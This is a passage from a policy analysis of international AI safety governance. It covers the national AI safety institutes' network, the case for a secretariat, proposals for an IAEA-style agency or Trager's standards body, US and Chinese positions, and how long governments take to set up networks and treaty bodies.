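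Officials who trust each other then swap methods, although the exchange is seldom equal. Slaughter relies on the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who studied securities, competition and environmental regulators and found that weaker states tend to adopt the rules of stronger ones, a pattern he called regulatory export. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, signed cooperation agreements with foreign regulators and trained hundreds of their staff. If a foreign regulator lacked the legal powers to follow American practice, the commission generally asked it to get them from its legislature. One regulator told Raustiala that the aim was to spread the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law.

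Raustiala expected convergence to be strongest where one agency dominates its field, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did in securities regulation. In competition policy, the European Union offered a rival to the American model, and countries adopted one or the other, or mixed them. AI testing looks more like competition policy, because a smaller member can choose among several leaders. Britain has the best-funded institute and a widely used testing tool, the US centre wrote the draft on which the Network based its guidance, and the EU has a regulator that can fine the makers of the most advanced models.

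Smaller members have their own reasons to join. Raustiala applied the economic idea of network effects to regulators. Just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, a common way of sharing evidence becomes more useful as more regulators adopt it. Training also helps governments that are willing to follow an agreement but do not know how. Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Slaughter cites, argued that states often break complex international rules because they lack staff and information, and that help works better than punishment in such cases. An institute that agrees with guidance on evaluations still cannot follow it without staff who can run them.

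A country can also learn from others and keep its own policy. Slaughter calls this informed divergence, and gives the hypothetical example of American judges who learn that most foreign courts forbid hate speech and decide, with reasons, to keep protecting it. Something similar happened when Canada's institute found that prompts meant to catch malicious use did not work for Cantonese speakers in Canada. A network can be useful even when its members act differently, if they know where they differ and why.

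Shared methods spread further once somebody writes them down in a form others can copy. Slaughter takes an example from Andres Rigo, a former World Bank general counsel. The Bank wrote procurement guidelines for its own use and later made them part of every loan agreement. Its officials then advised the UN commission that drafted a model law on procurement, and more than 20 countries used that model for their own legislation. Slaughter thinks such documents appeal to officials partly because an official choosing between competing consultants can defend an internationally approved text to a superior.

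The World Bank has more leverage than the Network because it lends money and could write its guidelines into loan contracts. The Network can rely only on the quality of its documents, and its members have not yet agreed on a common form for reporting evaluations.

Reputation gives members some reason to keep their agreements. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, as Slaughter reports, argued that each member must follow common norms to protect its standing among its peers, and that outsiders trust members more because they know about this pressure. In the first joint test, three institutes' scores for the same model were printed next to each other, so a careless method would have been visible to everyone. Slaughter notes that a regulator usually cannot replace a foreign colleague who has a bad name, as a trader can stop dealing with a cheat. A network can keep the offender off its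 committees or cut off access to shared information, but the institutes could hardly do this to the US centre, since most of the leading developers are American.

The last step is domestic adoption, where the institutes differ most from the regulators Slaughter and Raustiala studied. A securities regulator persuaded of a foreign method can write it into a rule. The British institute can use a new method in its own tests, recommend it to ministers, and build it into software that others choose to download. The US centre can publish it as guidance. The EU AI Office can ask for documents and impose fines, so a common method might gain legal force in the EU sooner than in most other places. For most members, common practice will mean that their own evaluators work the same way. Company behaviour would change only if companies or legislators decided to adopt the method too.

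The evidence for the whole chain is limited. Slaughter wrote that she could not support her claims systematically and had to generalise from clusters of examples. She also wrote that nobody had good evidence of how far national rules had converged or how much networks had contributed, and that finding out would take painstaking research country by country. In a later piece for strategy+business, she recalled that in 1996 she had been optimistic enough to call government networks "a kind of panacea". The institutes' record is consistent with the early steps, since their teams corrected errors and copied methods, but it is too short to show much about the last step.

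### What a small secretariat adds

A secretariat can be useful without any power over the members, most obviously by keeping knowledge that might otherwise be lost when officials change jobs and governments reorganise. The US institute, for example, has changed its name since 2024. The Global Donor Platform's *Thematic Multi Stakeholder Networks* (2019), a background paper from a group of aid donors, says that a secretariat can help a network remember what it has tried and learn from it. The paper also warns that a secretariat's size, funding and staff limit what it can do, and recommends that members agree early on what they expect from it.

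Setting the agenda and following up go together. Somebody has to send the papers, note who promised what, and ask about it three months later. Interpreting test results, for example, was in the members' 2024 plans but not in their 2026 guidance. They may have had good reasons, such as wanting to start with something easier. But a secretariat with a list of unfinished business would at least have put it back on the agenda at each meeting.

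Drafting is more delicate, because when one member writes the first version, the others have to ask which choices serve the group and which serve the author. The other members may well have wondered this about the Network's guidance, which builds on a US draft. A drafter who works for all ten members would remove or reduce that suspicion. Slaughter makes a similar point about the eight information agencies that the European Union created between 1990 and 1997. Their main job was to collect data and pass it on, and their powers were limited so that they would not take over from national authorities. They could be effective only if people believed them, which depended on their being independent and acting as an honest broker between the national authorities.

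A secretariat can also establish facts that a member would prefer to leave alone. Slaughter describes the environmental commission that Canada, Mexico and the United States set up alongside their 1994 trade agreement. Citizens and campaign groups could complain that a country was failing to enforce its own environmental laws. The secretariat decided whether a complaint was credible. If the three environment ministers then voted to go ahead, it gathered evidence, including from outside experts, and wrote a factual record, which was published only if the ministers voted to do so. Neither the secretariat nor the ministers could rule that a country had broken its laws. When Slaughter wrote, it was too early to tell how well this worked, and many campaigners wanted stronger powers. The commission still shows that a small staff can do much of the work while members control whether an investigation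 goes ahead and whether its findings are published.

Even neutral staff influence outcomes. Keohane and Nye observed that international organisations can influence how officials define an issue and can help like-minded parts of different governments form coalitions. Whoever writes the agenda has some of that influence, which is one way a secretariat can gain more power than its members intended.

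### Forty-five channels or ten

The usual argument for a secretariat is that it reduces the number of communication channels. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels, since each member can talk to *n* − 1 others and each channel connects two members. With a secretariat, each member needs only one channel, for a total of *n*.

| Members | Channels between every pair | Channels through a secretariat | Channels each member must maintain without a secretariat |
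|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 19 |

Doubling a network's membership roughly quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the number of links to a secretariat. Suppose each pair, or each member and the secretariat, holds a one-hour call every month with one person on each side. Ten members talking in pairs would spend 90 staff hours a month, and twenty would spend 380. With a secretariat, the totals would be 20 and 40. The saving matters most to small institutes. In a ten-member network, an institute with 100 technical staff can spare someone for nine calls a month, while one with a handful of people may not manage it.

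The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because members don't have to use every channel. They could hold a single one-hour group call, which takes ten staff hours for ten people, less than either arrangement. But each person then has six minutes to speak, or three if there are twenty members, and the call has to span time zones from Ottawa to Canberra. Group calls work well for announcements but poorly for finding out why two test results differ.

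A member can also serve as the centre instead of a secretariat. If one member coordinates, as Britain has done since December 2025, the other nine need one channel each, or nine in total. By this measure the Network already has nearly everything a secretariat could give it, but it lacks a centre that belongs to all the members and will still be there when one government loses interest.

The usefulness of a central office depends on what members share as well as on the number of channels. An office can pass on a meeting date or a reporting template without loss. A finding about how to get round a model's safeguards is harder to route this way, because the sender has to trust the office as well as the recipient. Britain and Canada renewed their direct partnership although both belong to the Network. A secretariat would probably take over much of the routine traffic and leave sensitive exchanges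 to pairs of members that already trust each other.

### Three ways to run a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (2008), by the organisation scholars Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis, offers a more careful way to decide when a network needs a centre. It distinguishes three arrangements. Under shared governance, the members run the network together. Under a lead organisation, one member runs it on behalf of the others. In the third arrangement, members set up a separate administrative body, which may be a single coordinator or an office with a staff and a board. Among the global public policy networks that Witte and colleagues describe, the World Health Organization coordinated the Roll Back Malaria initiative much as a lead organisation would. The Global Water Partnership, which had helped to start almost 20 national partnerships by 2003, had its own small secretariat in Stockholm.

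Provan and Kenis argued that the best arrangement for a network depends on four conditions: how widely members trust one another, how many members there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much the network needs skills at its centre. Those skills include coordinating tasks that depend on each other and dealing with outsiders on the group's behalf.

| Arrangement | Trust | Members | Agreement on goals | Need for central skills |
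|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | High and widely spread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Low overall, centred on the lead | A moderate number | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate, with members watching the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

With ten members, the Network is already rather large for shared governance, and trust among them is uneven. Britain has close ties with the United States and Canada, and Japan and South Korea have begun to hold workshops together, but there is little public sign of similar links between, for example, Kenya and France. The members agree well enough on how to measure but less on what the measurements are for, since the EU enforces a law and the US centre's declared purposes include promoting innovation and American values. The Network needs only modest central skills as long as it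 plans occasional joint tests and drafts guidance for members to sign.

These conditions favour a lead organisation, which the Network has. Provan and Kenis also expected networks that change their form of governance to become more centralised and seldom move back. The Network's short history fits this so far, as institutes took turns leading projects until Britain became coordinator for all of them.

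New tasks would change the assessment more than new members would. If the institutes began to send one another incident alerts, someone would have to receive a warning at night, judge how serious it was and decide whom to call. If they built a common store of secret test questions, someone would have to guard it and record who had seen what. Both tasks would create what Provan and Kenis would call a high need for central skills, which favours a separate body. But Provan and Kenis also thought such a body works best when members largely agree on goals, and the Network's members might not agree on which incidents deserve an alert. Adding members would both strengthen and weaken the case for a separate body, since a larger group needs a centre more but probably agrees on less.

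Provan and Kenis built their model for organisations such as the health and welfare agencies that serve one community, so it is only a rough guide to cooperation among states. Such agencies usually operate under the same law and often depend on the same funders, who can step in if cooperation breaks down. Nobody has that power over Japan and the European Union. A lead organisation among states is also part of a government with its own foreign policy and its own companies to promote, so members may resent its role more than one clinic resents another's. Trust is less secure too, because a minister who has never met the staff of two institutes can quickly end an exchange that has worked well for years.

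## What would a new central agency for AI do, and who wants one?

A treaty agency is harder for a minister to leave than an exchange between two institutes, and if one country does leave, the agency's staff keep working for the remaining members. Most people who want such an agency for AI have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three co-founders of OpenAI, proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Others suggested copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments, or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for civil aviation. Within a year the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to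 Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The idea came back in 2026, when the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members on 21 September to explore a new international institution. Two days later Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control, as News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports.

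### Five jobs for an agency

An agency could have up to five functions, and states would have to give up something different for each.

| Function | What the agency would do | What states would have to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Write common rules for tests and safeguards | Little, unless a majority can bind the rest |
| Incident registry | Collect reports of serious failures and warn other countries | Permission to send warnings without clearing each one |
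| Independent testing | Evaluate advanced models itself | Access to models that companies have not released |
| Verification | Check that companies and states keep their commitments | A right to enter laboratories and data centres and read records |
| Slowdown | Order a pause when models become too dangerous | A decision that overrides national policy on industry and defence |

Setting standards would require governments to delegate less power than an agency's other possible tasks. In October Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, called for minimum standards for AI testing, similar to those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*. An agency could draft these standards as the Network does now, leaving every government free to ignore them. It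 would need more power only if members agreed to be bound by majority votes.

Gill also said that ad hoc arrangements cannot handle sharing information about incidents. A registry would need staff to receive reports, remove trade secrets and decide whom to warn. Its founders would have to decide whether it could issue a warning before the company's home government approved it. Without a US federal law requiring companies to report incidents, the registry would probably have little information from the US, where most leading developers are based.

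Independent testing would matter most to governments that have no institute. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer detection software that was built with data from rich countries and misdiagnoses patients in poorer ones. An agency could test such products on behalf of the countries that buy them. Getting access to the most advanced models would be harder. Developers would hesitate to give an international staff the versions with weakened safeguards that they give the US centre, and the US government might well forbid it.

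An agency would need inspectors to verify compliance. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how they might question employees about their projects, examine data centre hardware by hand, and use AI agents to search a company's records for possible violations. The article compares this with the inspection of nuclear plants and banks, and predicts that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide. No government currently gives foreign officials this kind of access to its AI companies.

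The most far-reaching power proposed for a central agency is the power to trigger a slowdown in AI development. The Korea Times commentary *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) treats a slowdown as the immediate goal because it would allow time to set up verification, independent assessment and incident monitoring. It proposes voluntary pledges between laboratories first, then binding rules and an international enforcement body. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed four levels of coordination with China in a September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises and criticises the essay.

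An agency with the power to slow AI development would need an agreed trigger for using it. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to require extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but they have no common benchmark. An agency would therefore first have to work out how to get comparable results from tests of the same model, which the Network is already trying to do.

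A weaker version of the trigger would leave the decision with governments. The leaders who made the September appeal want an institution that can convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Even this power to call a meeting involves some delegation, because somebody has to announce that a particular model has crossed a threshold. The developer and its home government would have strong reason to dispute the test.

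### One agency or several bodies

The Carnegie Endowment paper argues against giving all of this to a single organisation. It predicts that AI governance will become a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, special funds, development banks and a coalition of cities.

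One reason to prefer separate bodies is that the work varies. A panel that reviews research needs scientists from many countries, while a body concerned with military uses of AI needs diplomats and some secrecy. Membership can also vary, so governments can discuss the benefits of AI at the UN and keep sensitive tests among a few states that trust one another. Separate bodies can also begin with non-binding agreements, whereas a treaty is slow to negotiate and ratify and, for many AI issues, probably impossible in the near future.

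The paper concedes that the arrangement has drawbacks. Without central coordination, several bodies may do the same job while another job goes undone, and governments are harder to hold to account. A government that dislikes one institution can turn to another or found a rival. This weakens cooperation most between countries such as the United States and China, the two that matter most for advanced AI.

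In December 2023 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had 39 expert members, published a preliminary report. It assumed that there would be more than one institution, but initially left open whether they should be individual institutions or a network.

Leaving countries out matters more for some tasks than for others. Six governments that adopt a common reporting template can read one another's results even if no other country joins, but if only six accept limits on training, a developer can move its work to a seventh. Central authority is therefore most useful for verification and slowdowns, where it needs nearly every important country to join, and less useful for standards, where a group of willing countries can start without it.

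### How far the nuclear comparison goes

IAEA inspectors make routine visits to sites that states have declared, and can demand access at short notice to resolve suspicions. The blog Continuations proposes a similar organisation for data centres, which would track processors and memory much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. It argues that this would be easier than the IAEA's job, because advanced AI chips pass through supply chains with only a few chokepoints.

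The supply chain for advanced chips has chokepoints. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group write that the most advanced chip-making machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, which depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Moving each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so nobody could do it unnoticed. The group proposes a pause in which factories stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones. It thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If developers learn to do the same training with a tenth of the chips, counting chips will no longer be a reliable way for inspectors to enforce the pause.

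The New Indian Express commentary raises the harder problem of verification. Amodei's model for a limit on the speed of AI development was the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which capped missiles that satellites could count. But a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The commentary notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground ones, because nobody could detect underground tests from a distance.

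Supporters of inspection can reply that inspectors inside the building could see which programs were running and ask the engineers why. The Mint article adds that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond current models, and would have to pretend throughout that the chips were doing something else. Small training runs on a single computer may be impossible to detect, as the group admits. So inspectors could probably catch a large secret project if they had generous access, but they would learn very little without it. Finished models would be harder to track, because a model is a file, and stealing or smuggling a copy leaves the original in place.

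The record of nuclear agreements is disputed. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that the world had five recognised nuclear-armed states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. Protection surely mattered, but four is a small number for more than half a century. Three of the four, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving. These cases show that the treaty is weak against countries that refuse it, but they are weaker evidence of how well inspection works in countries that accept it.

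The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most members to accept inspectors but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. The same exemption would be a greater weakness in an AI agency. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, according to The Korea Times, so the agency would have little to inspect unless both governments let it into their countries' laboratories.

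The IAEA's history offers some encouragement that rivals can cooperate. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean science university KAIST, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union founded the agency with other states in 1957, in the middle of an arms race. Lee argues in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* that they did so because both understood that nuclear weapons could destroy them. Lee presumes that Washington and Beijing also recognise that uncontrollable AI could be catastrophic for both. Distrust holds them back, since each fears that the other would speed up while it slowed down.

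### What leaders asked for in September

The September appeal began when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada was in, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the appeal on 21 September.

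*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and ensure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states.

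The third request is weaker than some of the headlines suggested. The Straits Times described the text as a call for binding government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in it. The Hindustan Times headline, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, is more accurate. The appeal does not create an agency, set thresholds or require tests, and governments would have to negotiate all of that. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown either.

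The 22 original signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, South Africa and Kazakhstan. The leaders of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore also signed, and they represent half the members of the institutes' Network. The leaders of the other five members, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States, did not sign, and neither did China's. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal by the end of October, according to the commentary *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026), which suggests that middle powers make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and audits. Most of the governments behind the appeal have good reason to want a say because they use AI developed in other countries, which also means they have few laboratories for an agency to inspect.

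The two initiators had slightly different bodies in mind. A News reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb also preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the plan merely because of the UN label. DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, based on a Politico report, takes this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, since both groups are more focused than the UN.

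### A convention, a framework and a summit in Barbados

Singapore went further than the appeal it had signed. At the General Assembly in September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Governments can sign one without agreeing on inspections or thresholds, and can decide afterwards how large a staff it needs. But the difficult negotiations come later, when countries that have signed the general text may refuse the specific one.

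In September, UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal and repeated its request for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. But on 23 November, at a UN-Barbados summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, he asked member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The elements listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage this alone, but not an agency.

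"Oversight" could still mean several things. Before the summit, Gill told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the framework should have "independent and credible oversight" but would not be uniform global regulation. Countries would make different choices but share some features, such as common terms, comparable evaluations and lessons from serious incidents. A panel of auditors, a small UN office or national institutes checking one another's work could provide that kind of oversight. Each would require countries to delegate less authority than an inspectorate would.

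Gill counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their speeches at the 2026 General Assembly, up from about 50 the year before. Many of them worry less about runaway models than about having no influence over products made elsewhere. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that her government should buy a company's models only if it can cut off access to them in an emergency. Barbados could put that condition in its contracts without a new agency, although a small customer may not get the terms it wants.

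In a video message, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, also said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell their products. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by then. Guterres also proposed a global fund to help countries build the capacity to test AI. The nuclear bargain included something similar, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries a way to share information about peaceful nuclear power. An agency that only imposed duties would attract fewer poor countries than one that also trained their evaluators.

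Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. The 2025 Red Lines appeal urged governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026, but the leaders in Bridgetown were still asking for discussions to start.

### Objections from Washington

The United States has rejected a global agency more firmly than any other country. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the country would refuse any "globalist scheme" for controlling superintelligence, the word he now prefers to AI. The next day Kratsios said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He told other governments to regulate for their own people, as Congress would for Americans.

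This objection is partly about sovereignty. A foreign body with power over American laboratories would make decisions for voters who had not chosen it, and the White House regards those laboratories as the country's main advantage over China. The objection is also about speed and bureaucracy. In February Kratsios had argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore in October that cybersecurity could not wait for institutions with "slow-moving, bureaucratized deliberation". He wanted willing partners to act together without seeking an agreement that everyone could accept.

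Cairncross has a point about cybersecurity, where a warning that arrives after a week of consultation may be useless. But the objection applies to any body that needs wide agreement before it acts, including a network of ten institutes that works by consensus. An agency with standing permission to send out alerts might be faster than such a body. The need for speed therefore seems to be a reason to design the agency's powers carefully, but the objection about sovereignty would remain even if the agency were fast.

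The administration supports some testing. Kratsios told the Security Council that the government had worked with the leading laboratories on evaluations and had set up clearing houses for software weaknesses. The US centre also remains in the Network, which has no power over it.

American industry's position is closer to that of the other governments than to that of its own. Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council on the same day as Kratsios and urged countries to cooperate on the risks. Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models, according to Digi24's *SUA resping „controlul global” al inteligenței artificiale*. Thousands of AI company employees had already signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the automation of AI research, the Free Beacon reports. Established companies may gain from rules that slow down newcomers,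 as Lee suspects, but the employees and executives asking for outside control know more about what their models can do than most diplomats.

Christopher Painter, who coordinated cyber policy at the US State Department under Presidents Obama and Trump, told Politico, according to Digi24, that other countries could achieve only limited results without the United States, where many of the laboratories are. This is hard to dispute for inspection but less clear for standards, because American companies also sell to Europe and Asia.

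### China's support and China's alternative

China presents itself as the more cooperative power. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). After Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Lagardien, *China can reel in the runaway world*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the technology to stay under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

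It is hard to tell how much of this China would put into practice. Beijing risks little by supporting UN oversight while Washington blocks it, and China was not among the original signatories of the September appeal. Lee thinks Chinese leaders have their own motive, because an AI system that hacked state institutions or spread disorder would threaten the stability they value. But there is no public sign that China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

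In July 2026 China announced its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries, according to *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, an opinion article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo by a former official who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The organisation is meant to help developing countries adopt AI, and will invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. All the founding members are partners in China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment. The organisation resembles the rival institution that the Carnegie Endowment paper warned about in 2024, but it seems to focus mainly on access to AI, which would be secondary for the Network and the proposed agency.

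Some researchers would put off the question of an agency. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution, recommends a technical exchange between the two countries on testing, cyber threats and biological misuse, and advises against treating the talks as arms control. The exchange could grow into a wider network of officials if it worked. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 led to an appeal and a summit, but did not change the American position on an agency.

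### Trager's middle form

A proposal published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December is meant to get round this obstacle (Trager, 2026). Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present. He proposes a standards organisation that would assess states, leave companies to their own governments and send no inspectors into laboratories. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists the countries that fail to apply them.

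The founders would set up the organisation through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. Members would then adopt safety standards together and write them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose severe biological risks, require companies to accept monitoring and outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop the process. The organisation would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not.

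Members would trade AI technology only with countries that passed. They could refuse to import products from companies whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries, and could withhold chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. Trager gives the example of the Netherlands, which could withhold its chip-making machines. Germany could likewise withhold its optics, and South Korea its memory chips. The organisation would also receive data from firms that provide computing power to developers, and some from the developers themselves.

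In the terms of the delegation table, Trager's organisation would set standards and do limited verification. States would let it judge whether they meet those standards, which is a good deal more power than the Network has but much less than a right to inspect companies. Each member would still decide how to respond to a country that failed, so the organisation could not shut down a laboratory or order a pause.

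Trager argues that checking compliance would be easy because laws are public. The agency's staff could read American statutes and executive orders to find out whether the United States makes companies report incidents, without visiting the companies. It would be harder to check how governments apply their rules. For example, the EU gave its AI Office strong legal powers but too few staff, which nobody could have learned from reading the AI Act. Governments can also keep rules secret, as the White House did with its testing framework. The data from computing providers would help fill this gap if the providers' governments allowed them to share it.

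The threat of losing trade also depends on who joins. Of the five suppliers in Trager's examples, Germany and the Netherlands were original signatories of the September appeal, but the others, including Japan and Taiwan, were not. A government that withheld parts or machines from the United States would be confronting its most important ally, and would lose access to American models and chips in return. Trager nevertheless thinks the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did, and that the organisation could start work within months.

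The Financial Action Task Force was easier to create. The leaders of the G7 set it up in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and the United States was one of the countries behind it. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. An AI body could start with a similar paragraph at one of the 2027 meetings Gill mentioned: a UN dialogue in New York in May, a summit in Switzerland in June and a G20 meeting in Manchester in December. But G20 declarations normally need the agreement of every member, including the United States and China.

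## Are networks faster than treaty organisations?

Trager expects his standards organisation could start work within months. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, thinks international institutions deliberate too slowly to help with cybersecurity. Both could be right about the same body, because governments can set one up quickly and then wait years for it to decide anything. Its members may take longer still to do what they have agreed.

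"Fast" can refer to how quickly governments set up a body, how quickly its members agree on a rule, or how quickly they apply the rule at home. Most claims about the speed of networks are about setting them up. For AI safety, how quickly members apply the rule matters most, because guidance on testing doesn't make anyone safer until evaluators and companies follow it.

### The case for networks

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim, that networks are the only form of international cooperation that can respond to the pace of AI development. Several groups can work on the same problem at once, so a dispute in one doesn't stop the others. Kerry and colleagues accept some overlap because it lets governments see which efforts succeed. They also think that small groups of like-minded rich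 countries agree more easily and have the experts and legal authority to deal with the main developers, while a larger or more centralised body would get caught up in bureaucracy and rivalry between states.

Their main example is the response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Within a year, the G7 had begun talks on generative AI and adopted a code of conduct for developers, the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from companies, and 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Kerry and colleagues call this a six-month response, but the summit came about eleven months after ChatGPT's release, which is still quick for diplomacy.

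The G7's earlier work on AI was much slower. Japan raised the subject with the other members in 2016, and the G7 asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to take it up. The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019. The G7 also began planning a Global Partnership on AI under the Canadian and French presidencies of 2018 and 2019, and launched it in 2020 with 15 members. The same governments were working in the same informal way, so something other than the form of the group must explain why they moved faster in 2023.

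The commentary is also a weaker argument against treaties than it first appears. The "network of networks" that Kerry and colleagues praise includes two treaty organisations, the OECD and the UN, and a binding convention on AI that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. They oppose a single body in charge of everything, so several treaty organisations with separate jobs would be consistent with their argument.

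The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments choose informal agreements when they want to act quickly, avoid ratification, avoid conspicuous promises, or keep the option of changing the terms. In 2013 Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal applied similar reasoning to informal organisations such as the G7, whose members meet regularly without a treaty or a permanent staff. These are easy to set up and leave governments free to act as they like. A formal organisation takes more effort to set up but is better at routine administration and at holding members to their commitments. If this is right, informal bodies should do well at getting started and perhaps at reaching agreements, but have more trouble applying them.

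### How long governments take to set up a body

| Body | Legal basis | Starting point | Body in place | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Treaty | States sign the convention, December 1944 | Convention takes effect, April 1947 | 2 years 4 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Treaty | US proposal, December 1953 | Statute takes effect, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
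| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Treaty | Convention opens for signature, January 1993 | Convention takes effect, April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| International Energy Agency | Treaty and OECD decision | US proposal, December 1973 | Governments sign the treaty, November 1974 | 11 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution | Agreement in principle, September 2024 | Assembly sets up the panel, August 2025 | 11 months |
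| Basel Committee | Decision of central bank governors | A German bank fails, June 1974 | First meeting, February 1975 | 8 months |
| The institutes' Network | Joint statement | Statement of intent, May 2024 | Launch, November 2024 | 6 months |

The two networks took six and eight months to set up, while the treaty bodies for aviation, atomic energy and chemical weapons took between two and more than four years. Much of the difference is due to ratification. The chemical weapons convention, for example, could not take effect until 180 days after 65 states had ratified it, and parliaments have little reason to hurry to ratify a treaty that other states have not ratified.

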